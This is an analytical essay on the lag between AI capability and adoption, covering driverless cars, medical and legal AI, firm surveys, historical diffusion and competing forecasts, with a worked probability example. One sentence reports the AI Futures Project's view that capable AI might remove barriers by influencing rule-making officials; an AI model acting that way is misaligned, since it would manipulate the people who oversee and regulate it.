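| Driverless taxis, US | Early 2020s for city safety; cost not yet matched | Little needed in Arizona; August 2023 for full paid service in San Francisco | October 2020 | Over 500,000 rides a week (November 2026) | The driving system |
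| Digital reactor protection, older US plants | 1995, in a new British plant | 2010 | 2011 | A few plants | Approval, and little to gain |

First use usually followed quickly once regulators gave permission. Clinics started using AI eye exams in the year the FDA authorised them, and Doctronic had a working service about two months after signing its agreement with Utah. The cases differ much more in the time from first use to routine use. Hospitals used sepsis alerts, and lawyers used chatbots for research, before either tool worked well enough, so the lag from capability to use is negative in both cases.

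### How slow everybody else is

Most firms can't point to any benefit from AI, so regulation may not be the reason that a hospital that has bought it can't either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about as many said the same of productivity. Only about 60 per cent expect no effect on jobs over the next three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

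Other surveys have similar findings. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that about 70 per cent of euro area firms use AI but only 7 per cent use it significantly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 review by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, concludes that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far.

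Some productivity gains may be appearing. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), American executives said AI had made their firms more productive, though the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but this explained little of the national increase.

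Regulation can account only for the part of a lag that exceeds this ordinary slowness:

$$L_{\text{excess}} = L_{\text{regulated}} - L_{\text{baseline}}$$

If banks take nine years to adopt a kind of software that similar unregulated firms adopt in six, regulation explains at most three of the nine. Even those three years may have other causes, such as older computer systems.

Nobody seems to have measured both lags for closely matched tasks, so adoption rates are the best substitute. They don't show regulated sectors trailing in general. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives adoption rates for May 2026 of 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, 19.8 per cent across all firms and about 14 per cent in retail. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts professional services, which include law firms, at about 33 per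 cent at the end of 2025. Health care trailed both finance and professional services, partly because the statistics count drug companies as manufacturers.

Finance involves a lot of work with text and numbers, which suits AI, so the average firm is a poor comparison. The information sector, which includes software companies, is a closer one, and 39.7 per cent of its firms used AI. The gap of about six points between the two sectors is a rough estimate of how much supervision might hold finance back. The estimate is probably too high, since software companies have their own reasons to adopt AI early.

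The Census figures are far below the executives' 69 per cent mainly because the surveys measure different things. Allen compares a Census estimate of 18 per cent with one of 78 per cent from a survey of American executives. The Census figure is the share of firms that use AI, while the executives' figure is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses it. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 910. If only the big firm uses AI, adoption is 10 per cent by the first measure and 91 per cent by the second.

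Sector averages also hide what happens to individual tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A bank whose marketing staff write emails with a chatbot counts as an adopter even if it scores loans with a model from 2005. Regulation can therefore delay the use of AI in a licensed task by years without lowering the sector's adoption rate. The mortgage score, which lenders couldn't use for eight years after its release, is the clearest example.

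European data suggest other obstacles to AI adoption in general. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms complained of poor data, missing expertise, incompatible systems or no obvious use for AI. This link strengthened over the period, while the links with cost, legal uncertainty and privacy worries weakened.

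Cette and colleagues associate lower AI adoption with rules that limit competition among suppliers such as energy and telecoms companies, heavy regulation of digital markets, and strict rules on hiring and firing in industries with high staff turnover. Most of these rules do not license products. The causes are uncertain, because using AI can change which obstacles a firm notices. Still, the results fit what economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November, when they described AI use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

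### Telling slow institutions from missing reliability

Suppose doctors use two scan-reading tools, each for 5 per cent of the scans it could read. One tool is as good as a specialist, but no insurer pays for it. The other misses a rare cancer, and most of the doctors who tried it have stopped using it. Both passed their tests, so an analyst with only test scores and adoption rates would blame institutions for both delays, although the second is due to a flaw in the tool.

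Small tests make this mistake easy. If a tool fails badly in one case in 500, the chance that it gets through a test of 100 cases without a single bad failure is

$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$$

A system can pass a test and still have a problem that its users discover only after thousands of cases. Anyone who took the test as the capability date will count the years of repair as deployment lag. Driverless cars are the best example. The public waited 13 years after DARPA's staged city course in 2007 for driverless rides near Phoenix, but engineers spent much of that time making the cars good enough.

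Better evidence can separate the two causes, because they predict different results.

| What changes or gets measured | If the system isn't good enough | If institutions are slow |
|---|---|---|
| A legal or payment obstacle goes away | Use barely changes | Use rises |
| The same product operates under looser rules elsewhere | It has the same trouble there | It spreads faster there |
| The system improves while the rules stay the same | Use rises | Use barely changes |
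| The tool runs silently beside staff on real cases | It does worse than they do | It does as well as they do |

Looser rules wouldn't have fixed Waymo's freeway problems. The company also stopped freeway rides in states that hadn't banned them, so the fault was in the cars. By contrast, Scotland has used automated triage for eye screening since 2011, while England, with a similar public health service, still hasn't widely adopted it. Institutions probably explain much of that difference.

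Silent testing also shows that both explanations can be true of the same market. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight eye-screening systems on English patients' photographs. All eight caught the dangerous cases well, but some wrongly flagged far more healthy patients than others. A clinic therefore has good reason to refuse the worst system, though it may just be slow if it refuses the best.

Removing one obstacle to deployment gives us evidence only about that obstacle. AI eye exams stayed rare in the United States even after they had regulatory approval and a set price. The trouble more likely lies in how clinics organise their work than in the quality of the product, since every young person offered an on-the-spot exam in Wolf and colleagues' trial completed it.

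The two causes also reinforce each other, because makers who lack permission struggle to collect the real-world cases that would make their products reliable. A claim such as "70 per cent of the lag is institutional" would therefore be hard to defend for any of the ten cases.

### Three to five years, or forty

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the most quoted estimate for medicine in the *International AI Safety Report*. They write that diagnostic AI which matches doctors in research often needs three to five more years before widespread deployment, to allow for approval, training and integration into clinics. They cite a 2022 Brookings essay by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, which came out before hospitals adopted AI scribes and before most of the billing studies.

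Few of the medical cases fit a lag of three to five years. AI eye exams were still rare in 2023, seven years after the capability date. The software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms took ten years from FDA approval to reach 74 per cent of Medicare's screening mammograms, and even then it didn't help patients. AI scribes, by contrast, were in most of Epic's hospitals within about two years of becoming widely available. Three to five years may be a fair guess at how long a successful product needs to get through approval and payment, since the eye exam took almost six, but it is a poor guide to how long widespread use takes.

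Economists have measured much longer lags for older technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with newer ones spreading faster. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this kind of work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

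| Technology | Invented | Average years to reach a country |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags run from invention to a technology's estimated arrival in a country, which Fink and colleagues infer from the shape of that country's usage curve. A deployment lag starts later, when the technology works as well as what it replaces, and ends later, when it has had an effect. The averages also include poor countries that got electricity long after rich ones. So 41 years isn't comparable with three to five years, and neither figure can be used directly as an estimate for AI in American hospitals.

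The downward trend is real, but it predicts individual technologies badly. Fink and colleagues fit this line, where *D* is the lag in years:

$$\ln D = 4.35 - 0.0111 \times (\text{year of invention} - 1820)$$

The expected lag falls by about a tenth for each decade later a technology is invented. This trend line gives a lag of about 39 years for electricity, where the average was 49, and about 13 years for the internet, where the average was 6. For a technology invented in 2016, it gives about 9 years. Differences between technologies explain about 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries, considered alone, explain about 28 per cent. The lag therefore depends more on the technology than on the country, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate for "AI".

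Electricity can correctly be said to have taken 30, 40 or 50 years to spread, depending on what is measured. It reached American farm households more than 30 years after it reached the cities, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). American factories started to electrify in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the gains didn't appear in national productivity figures until the 1920s. Appel and colleagues also note that AI reached in two years an adoption rate that took the internet about five. That comparison is based on how many people use AI at all, which changes faster than the other measures.

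### What Covid-19 sped up

New vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the fastest before Covid-19, for mumps, took about four. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use nine days later. By late May 2021, about 16 months after the genome was published, half of American adults were fully vaccinated.

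Pfizer and BioNTech moved quickly but still ran a trial with more than 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. In the placebo group 162 people developed Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). Companies saved time by overlapping stages that they usually run one after another. Governments paid for manufacturing before anybody knew which vaccines would work, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in. The virus also spread so fast that the trial collected enough cases within months, and scientists had already been working on coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years.

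Telehealth is closer to the AI cases because the technology was old and the obstacles were permission and payment. Before the pandemic, Medicare paid for video appointments mainly for rural patients, who usually had to go to a clinic to take the call. Medicare lifted these limits in March 2020. The US health department counted about 840,000 Medicare telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

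That 63-fold increase overstates the effect of the looser rules, because patients were also afraid to sit in waiting rooms. Nearly half of Medicare patients used telehealth in the spring of 2020, but only about one in eight did so in late 2023, when most of the looser rules were still in force. That is still far more than before the pandemic.

Speed also led to mistakes. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June, after trials found no benefit. It also let companies sell antibody tests without its review, then tightened the policy within two months because many of the tests were inaccurate.

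The Covid-19 emergency didn't make weak AI usable, either. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine-learning models meant to detect the disease or predict its course from chest scans. They examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Doctors badly wanted such tools and regulators were unusually willing to help, so the obstacle was the models' lack of capability.

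The lag can therefore be much shorter when the technology works and somebody is willing to pay for speed. Vaccine makers had worldwide demand and governments that absorbed the financial risk. A company selling eye exams has neither, so the pandemic is better evidence that the lag can be short than that it will be.

### Which delays people study

Radiology and driverless cars became well-known cases because progress fell short of people's expectations. Few researchers study how long banks took to adopt spam filters, because there was little delay to explain. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make lags look longer than they usually are.

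Historical averages have the opposite bias because they leave out technologies that failed to spread. Fink and colleagues, like the economists whose method they follow, used only technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Suppose five of ten products spread after five years and the other five are still waiting after ten. The average lag is five years for the products that spread, but for all ten it is already at least 7.5 years and rising.

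The remedy is to choose products by their starting date and follow all of them, regardless of outcome. Wu and colleagues came close by looking up every procedure with its own AI billing code. The eye exam, the standard example of a medical AI that failed to spread, ranked second among the 16 procedures.

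## How current forecasts handle the lag

Most published forecasts of advanced AI predict when a capability will arrive but not when people will use it. Forecasts of economic effects depend on an assumption about the lag, but they rarely give it as a number of years. Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts arises because they predict different events. The rest is about how fast very capable AI would spread.

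### Forecasts that stop at capability

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model that estimates when AI will automate the work of an AI company. It starts from AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model extends the trend to a date when AI could do all of a company's coding, then estimates how much faster the company would produce better AI. One of its later milestones is AI that equals the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's December 2025 update forecasts full automation of coding about three years later than the version behind *AI 2027* did.

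None of these milestones requires a hospital, bank or court to use AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains that the group accepts this because its case for AI's importance rests mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models, so their lag may be close to zero. The forecast is reasonable for those adopters, but it doesn't cover when AI will change regulated fields such as radiology.

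Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model tracks spending on computing power, improvements in chips and algorithms, and the speedup from AI doing part of the research. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

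On Davidson's definition, AI can readily do a task if a business could profitably automate it after less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. This allows a little time for integration, but it assumes that the business starts promptly and leaves out approval, payment and liability. An American clinic could install an AI eye exam in well under a year, so the task might have counted as readily automatable by 2018 if clinics could make money on it. Five years later, almost no diabetic patients were getting these exams.

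Public forecasting sites also stay with capabilities because somebody has to be able to check the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95 per cent, but we can infer very little from that about when AI will do legal or medical work.

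### Why a gap of 69 years isn't a lag

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the same chance that by 2116 they could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor").

Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and full automation meant only that machines could be built to do each job. The 69 years between the two dates are therefore not the researchers' estimate of the deployment lag, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

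The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Some respondents may have pictured real workplaces when they read "occupation" and included adoption time in their answers, but nobody can tell how many. The gap is also unstable. The previous year's medians were 2060 and 2164, so an analyst who treated the difference as a lag would have seen it shrink from 104 years to 69 in one year.

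### Forecasts with adoption built in

GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, forecasts AI's impact directly. In the model, more computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI can automate a larger share of tasks, and automation makes the economy grow, which pays for more computing power. The model slows this loop with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to increase investment quickly. Users of the model can also slow the movement of workers into tasks that AI can't do.

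These frictions concern money and labour. GATE does not model regulators, insurers or liability rules, so it effectively treats every sector like copywriting, where a business can switch to AI as soon as it is cheaper. Its results could be fairly accurate for unregulated sectors and still place AI's impact on medicine far too early.

The economist Daron Acemoglu handled adoption very differently in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the productivity gain over ten years by multiplying three numbers: the share of work exposed to AI (about 20 per cent), the share of that work worth automating within the decade (23 per cent), and the average cost saving (about 15 per cent):

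$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.15 \approx 0.7\%$$

Acemoglu's estimated gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year. It depends heavily on the assumption that 23 per cent of the exposed work is worth automating. If the share were 80 per cent, the ten-year gain would be 2.4 per cent. The 23 per cent is the share that would be profitable to automate, so hospitals that wait for permission to automate such work would push the gain below Acemoglu's figure.

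*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the survey that best separates capability from impact. Respondents estimated how likely various levels of AI capability were, and then what the economy would look like at each one.

| Forecast | What it dates | How it treats the lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model | AI that automates an AI company's research, then AI that equals top experts | Leaves it out |
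| Davidson | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | Allows less than a year for integration |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines that could do every task or every occupation | Tells respondents to ignore adoption |
| GATE | Automation and economic growth | Makes rapid investment costly, but has no regulators |
| Acemoglu | Productivity gain over ten years | Uses one fixed share of work worth automating |
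| Karger and colleagues | Growth and jobs by 2030 and 2050 at each level of capability | Leaves it to each respondent |

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting competitions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took an average of eight hours, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

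They described three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outdo every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory.

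The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its actual use. A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Each scenario therefore describes when AI gains certain capabilities, and anyone forecasting AI's impact under that scenario has to estimate the deployment lag.

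On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. All the groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth over the five years to 2050, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | Overall forecast | If the rapid scenario comes true |
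|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the five years to 2030, every group's overall forecast of annual growth was between 2.4 and 2.5 per cent, and its rapid-scenario forecast was between 3.3 and 3.7 per cent. Economists' rapid-scenario growth would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast would. The rapid-scenario forecasts to 2030 are still below the average growth of 4.06 per cent from 1951 to 1973, and far below the roughly 30 per cent that some researchers have discussed AI producing.

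Economists also forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist. In the rapid scenario, they expect it to rise from about 3 per cent in 2024 to 24.2 per cent in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts passes 50 per cent in about 2044. So even if AI could beat people at most tasks by 2030, economists seem to expect about 14 more years before people use it in half of their working hours. This is a rough inference from group medians, and assistance is a much weaker condition than an effect on output or jobs.

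Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why such capable AI would add so little growth, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers. Many also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, notes that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

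The survey didn't ask for a lag in years, so its growth forecasts can be read in two ways. An economist who forecasts 3.5 per cent may expect large gains that arrive slowly or small gains that arrive quickly. The answers on work hours make the first reading more plausible but don't rule out the second.

The survey also has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom the researchers contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this. The survey showed historical data prominently next to the questions, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. A separate panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

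### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect explosive growth and people who expect very little would mostly agree if they pictured the same AI. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance, or spread, of the forecasts:

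$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S])$$

*Y* is economic growth and *S* is the AI scenario. The first term is the average spread of growth forecasts within a scenario, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The researchers then divided each term into people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between people. These are the shares for economists' forecasts of growth by 2030:

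| Source of the spread | Each person's own uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which level of AI will arrive | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI progress contributes very little to the differences between these economists' growth forecasts because they don't expect AI progress to change growth much. If two of them agree that the rapid scenario would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 7 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth within the rapid scenario runs from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a range of 1.6 points.

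The method understates disagreement about AI, because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios here. A quarter of economists give the slow scenario a probability below 17 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts in the table as disagreement about effects. But growth is only about 0.6 points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, so counting this difference as disagreement about AI would shift only about 2 per cent of the total spread and would not change the researchers' conclusion.

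A larger concern is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One respondent may picture AI that barely meets the description and another something far more capable, and the method would treat their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar AI. They also accept that the panel may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI progress, and those people are a large part of the public argument Cunningham was trying to explain.

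Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, 61 and 62 per cent respectively. Yet in the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3 per cent by 2050 and the economists 3.5 per cent. Among these respondents, at least, a better forecast of AI capabilities would leave most of their disagreement about growth unresolved.

### The argument over speed

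Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the slow view, expect impact to take decades even if AI improves very quickly, because each step from method to product to routine use has its own speed limit. Safety concerns slow the riskiest uses, and organisations add further delays. Much of what a company knows isn't written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each company. Firms also guard their data. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles by itself.

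*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that people confuse deployment with diffusion. ChatGPT can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability in a day, but almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The guide also disputes the claim that doctors are rapidly handing over risky decisions to AI. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11 per cent of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024. The figure in the 2026 survey was 17 per cent, which is still modest growth for the use that matters most.

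The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis alert while its doctors ask a chatbot about their patients without telling anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is far above the association's figures, probably because the studies covered different doctors and used different questions. The group also thinks that sufficiently capable AI could help remove the remaining barriers, for example by influencing the officials who make the rules.

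*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adds two arguments their opponents might make. Earlier technologies required firms to reorganise jobs around them, but a flexible enough AI might adapt to existing jobs. A few nimble companies or lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI early and outcompete the rest, much as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws.

These replies are strongest where people can use AI without permission. Lawyers, for example, started using chatbots long before most firms had a policy on them. The replies are much weaker for licensed work. Even a hospital willing to take risks can't bill Medicare for a scan that no physician has read, so it has little chance of out-competing cautious hospitals by having AI read scans alone. Patients also can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was right, whereas Uber's customers could judge a ride for themselves.

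*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that diffusion will be slow and grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that AI resembles search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years, more than it resembles electricity or personal computers. It adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software. The comparison with search engines fits patients who ask a chatbot about a rash, but it fits a bank's credit model poorly, because the bank has to validate the model before using it, whereas people could use search engines without any validation.

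### Slow uptake as a sign of missing ability

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls the diffusion explanation for slow adoption "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself instead of risking a new hire.

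Patel thinks today's models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that engineers could easily train a model to solve. Patel answered that jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that training a model for each one would cost more than it saved. People can learn these tasks from a little feedback. Patel thought AI might need another 5 to 10 years to learn as well as people do.

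Patel and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that AI with human abilities would spread fast, but they disagree about how far away it is. If Patel is right, some of the delay that forecasters count as deployment lag is time before AI has the necessary capabilities. The narrow radiology tools fit this argument well.

Patel uses the writer Steven Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who fit into a new economy almost at once. The example works for a programmer, but a foreign surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of training before operating. Even workers with proven abilities face a long lag in a regulated sector, and AI systems often have no exam they can take to qualify.

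In a 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took a middle position on Patel's view. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he said companies were adopting AI quickly but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025 after growing about tenfold a year, and he expected that pace to start levelling off in 2026.

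### Evidence that would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them, because their claim is about how AI is used. Evidence against them would have to show deep use arriving in years rather than decades. The economists surveyed expect generative AI to assist about 10 per cent of American work hours in 2030, and 24 per cent in the rapid scenario. Reaching 24 per cent would be some evidence against the slow view, and stronger evidence if output or jobs in the same sectors had changed too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, although they expect outside obstacles to remain even then.

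The claim that AI will speed its own adoption is harder to test, because it mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet. If it is right, newer AI tools should get from a good test result to routine use faster than older ones did for similar tasks, even where the rules stay the same. Waymo's quicker openings in new cities fit this pattern, but companies also get better at opening in cities with practice. AI companies offer the fairest test, because they have the best models and few regulators, so the effect should be strongest there. The claim would fail that test if AI did most of their research work and the research still didn't speed up.

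The best evidence against Patel would be a system that matched people on real work, cost less, learned on the job and still found few buyers. AI eye exams come close, though Patel could fairly answer that a product for one task isn't a worker. Legal research fits his view better on adoption, which was quick, but not on impact, since firms' billable hours kept growing.

Patel's own test is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below what employers would pay for AI with human abilities. By 2030 he expects revenue in the hundreds of billions, with AI still unable to do much knowledge work. But competition lowers prices, so revenue can understate how useful AI is. If AI did $100 billion worth of work and rival companies cut the price to $5 billion, revenue would understate its usefulness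 by a factor of twenty. Counting the hours of paid work that AI replaces would be a better test, though few employers publish those figures.

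## Putting the lag into a forecast: a worked example

A forecaster can combine a capability date and a deployment lag with simple arithmetic. This example is a forecast of how much AI that can do most professional computer work will have changed the American economy by the end of 2035. The dates, lags and probabilities are illustrative, and forecasters should substitute their own.

### An impact that somebody can check

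"AI transforms health care" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look at the same hospitals in 2035 and disagree about whether it had happened. This example counts AI as having changed a sector once the sector needs a quarter fewer paid hours for the same output than it would have needed if its earlier trend had continued. Statistical agencies already publish hours and output by industry.

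The comparison with the trend matters because hours fall without AI too, and a forecaster who ignored this would credit AI with ordinary productivity growth. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year, a sector needs a quarter fewer hours for the same output after about 14 and a half years.

Agencies measure output poorly in some sectors, including health care. For a single task, a measure of use may work better, such as the share of diabetic patients who get an AI eye exam.

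### Distributions instead of single dates

Suppose the capability has a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2031 and a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2036. The lag is equally likely to be 3 or 6 years in lightly regulated work, and equally likely to be 5 or 15 years in regulated work. Five years is close to the time the American eye exam took to get approval and a national price. Fifteen years allows for a product that gets both and then goes unused.

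| Capability date | Chance | Light regulation, 3-year lag | Light regulation, 6-year lag | Regulated, 5-year lag | Regulated, 15-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 2031 | 2034 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 2031 | 50% | 2034 | 2037 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 2036 | 25% | 2039 | 2042 | 2041 | 2051 |

Each impact date has half the probability of its row. By the end of 2035, there is a 75 per cent chance that the capability has arrived and a 50 per cent chance that lightly regulated work has changed (12.5 per cent for each of the two dates in the first row, plus 25 per cent for 2034 in the second). The chance that regulated work has changed is only 12.5 per cent, because 2033 is its only impact date by then.

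In general, the chance of an impact by year *t* is

$$P(I \le t) = \sum_{c}\sum_{\ell} P(C = c)\,P(L = \ell \mid C = c)\,\mathbf{1}[c + \ell \le t]$$

*C* is the capability date, *L* is the lag and *I* is the impact date. The last term is 1 if *C* + *L* is no later than year *t*, and 0 otherwise.

A forecaster using single dates would add the average regulated lag of 10 years to 2031 and get 2041. That is a reasonable midpoint, but it leaves out a one in eight chance of an impact by 2033 and a one in eight chance that the impact will not come until 2051.

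The example is crude in two ways. It uses so few dates that extending the deadline by one year, to the end of 2036, raises the regulated figure from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent. A real forecast should use smooth curves or report several years. The table also treats an impact by 2051 as certain, although many innovations never spread. Adding a chance of "never" would lower the chances in every year.

### A lag that changes with events

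A lag is endogenous if it changes with capability, price, competition or policy. Utah shortened the legal part of the lag for prescription renewals by suspending its own rule. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments grant similar waivers widely, and that these cut the regulated lag to 4 years. The 2028 and 2031 capability dates would then both lead to an impact by 2035, so the chance would be 75 per cent with waivers. Overall it is

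$$0.8 \times 12.5\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 25\%$$

One policy change doubles the forecast, even though it probably won't happen. A 20 per cent chance of a serious accident that doubled both lags would lower the original forecast only from 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent, because that forecast is already so low.

The waiver calculation assumes that waivers are equally likely whenever the capability arrives, which may be wrong. If governments granted waivers only when the capability arrived in 2031, perhaps because they needed a few years of weaker systems to get used to the idea, the same 20 per cent overall chance would raise the forecast to 32.5 per cent. If waivers came only when the capability arrived in 2036, the forecast would stay at 12.5 per cent, because they would be too late to matter. A forecaster should therefore ask what would lead a government to grant a waiver, as well as how likely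 one is.

The method so far also starts the whole lag on the capability date, which is often wrong. Companies can apply with an earlier version of a system, regulators can draft rules for products that don't exist yet, and insurers can agree on a billing code. Let *A* be the date when approval and payment are ready, and *D* the time it then takes to fit the tool into work and spread it:

$$I = \max(C, A) + D$$

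Suppose the five-year lag consists of three years for approval and payment and two for everything else. If the capability arrives in 2031 and approval work starts then, the impact comes in 2036. If approval work starts in 2029 with a weaker version, it finishes in 2032 and the impact comes in 2034. Starting approval work two years earlier would alone raise the chance of an impact on regulated work by 2035 from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent.

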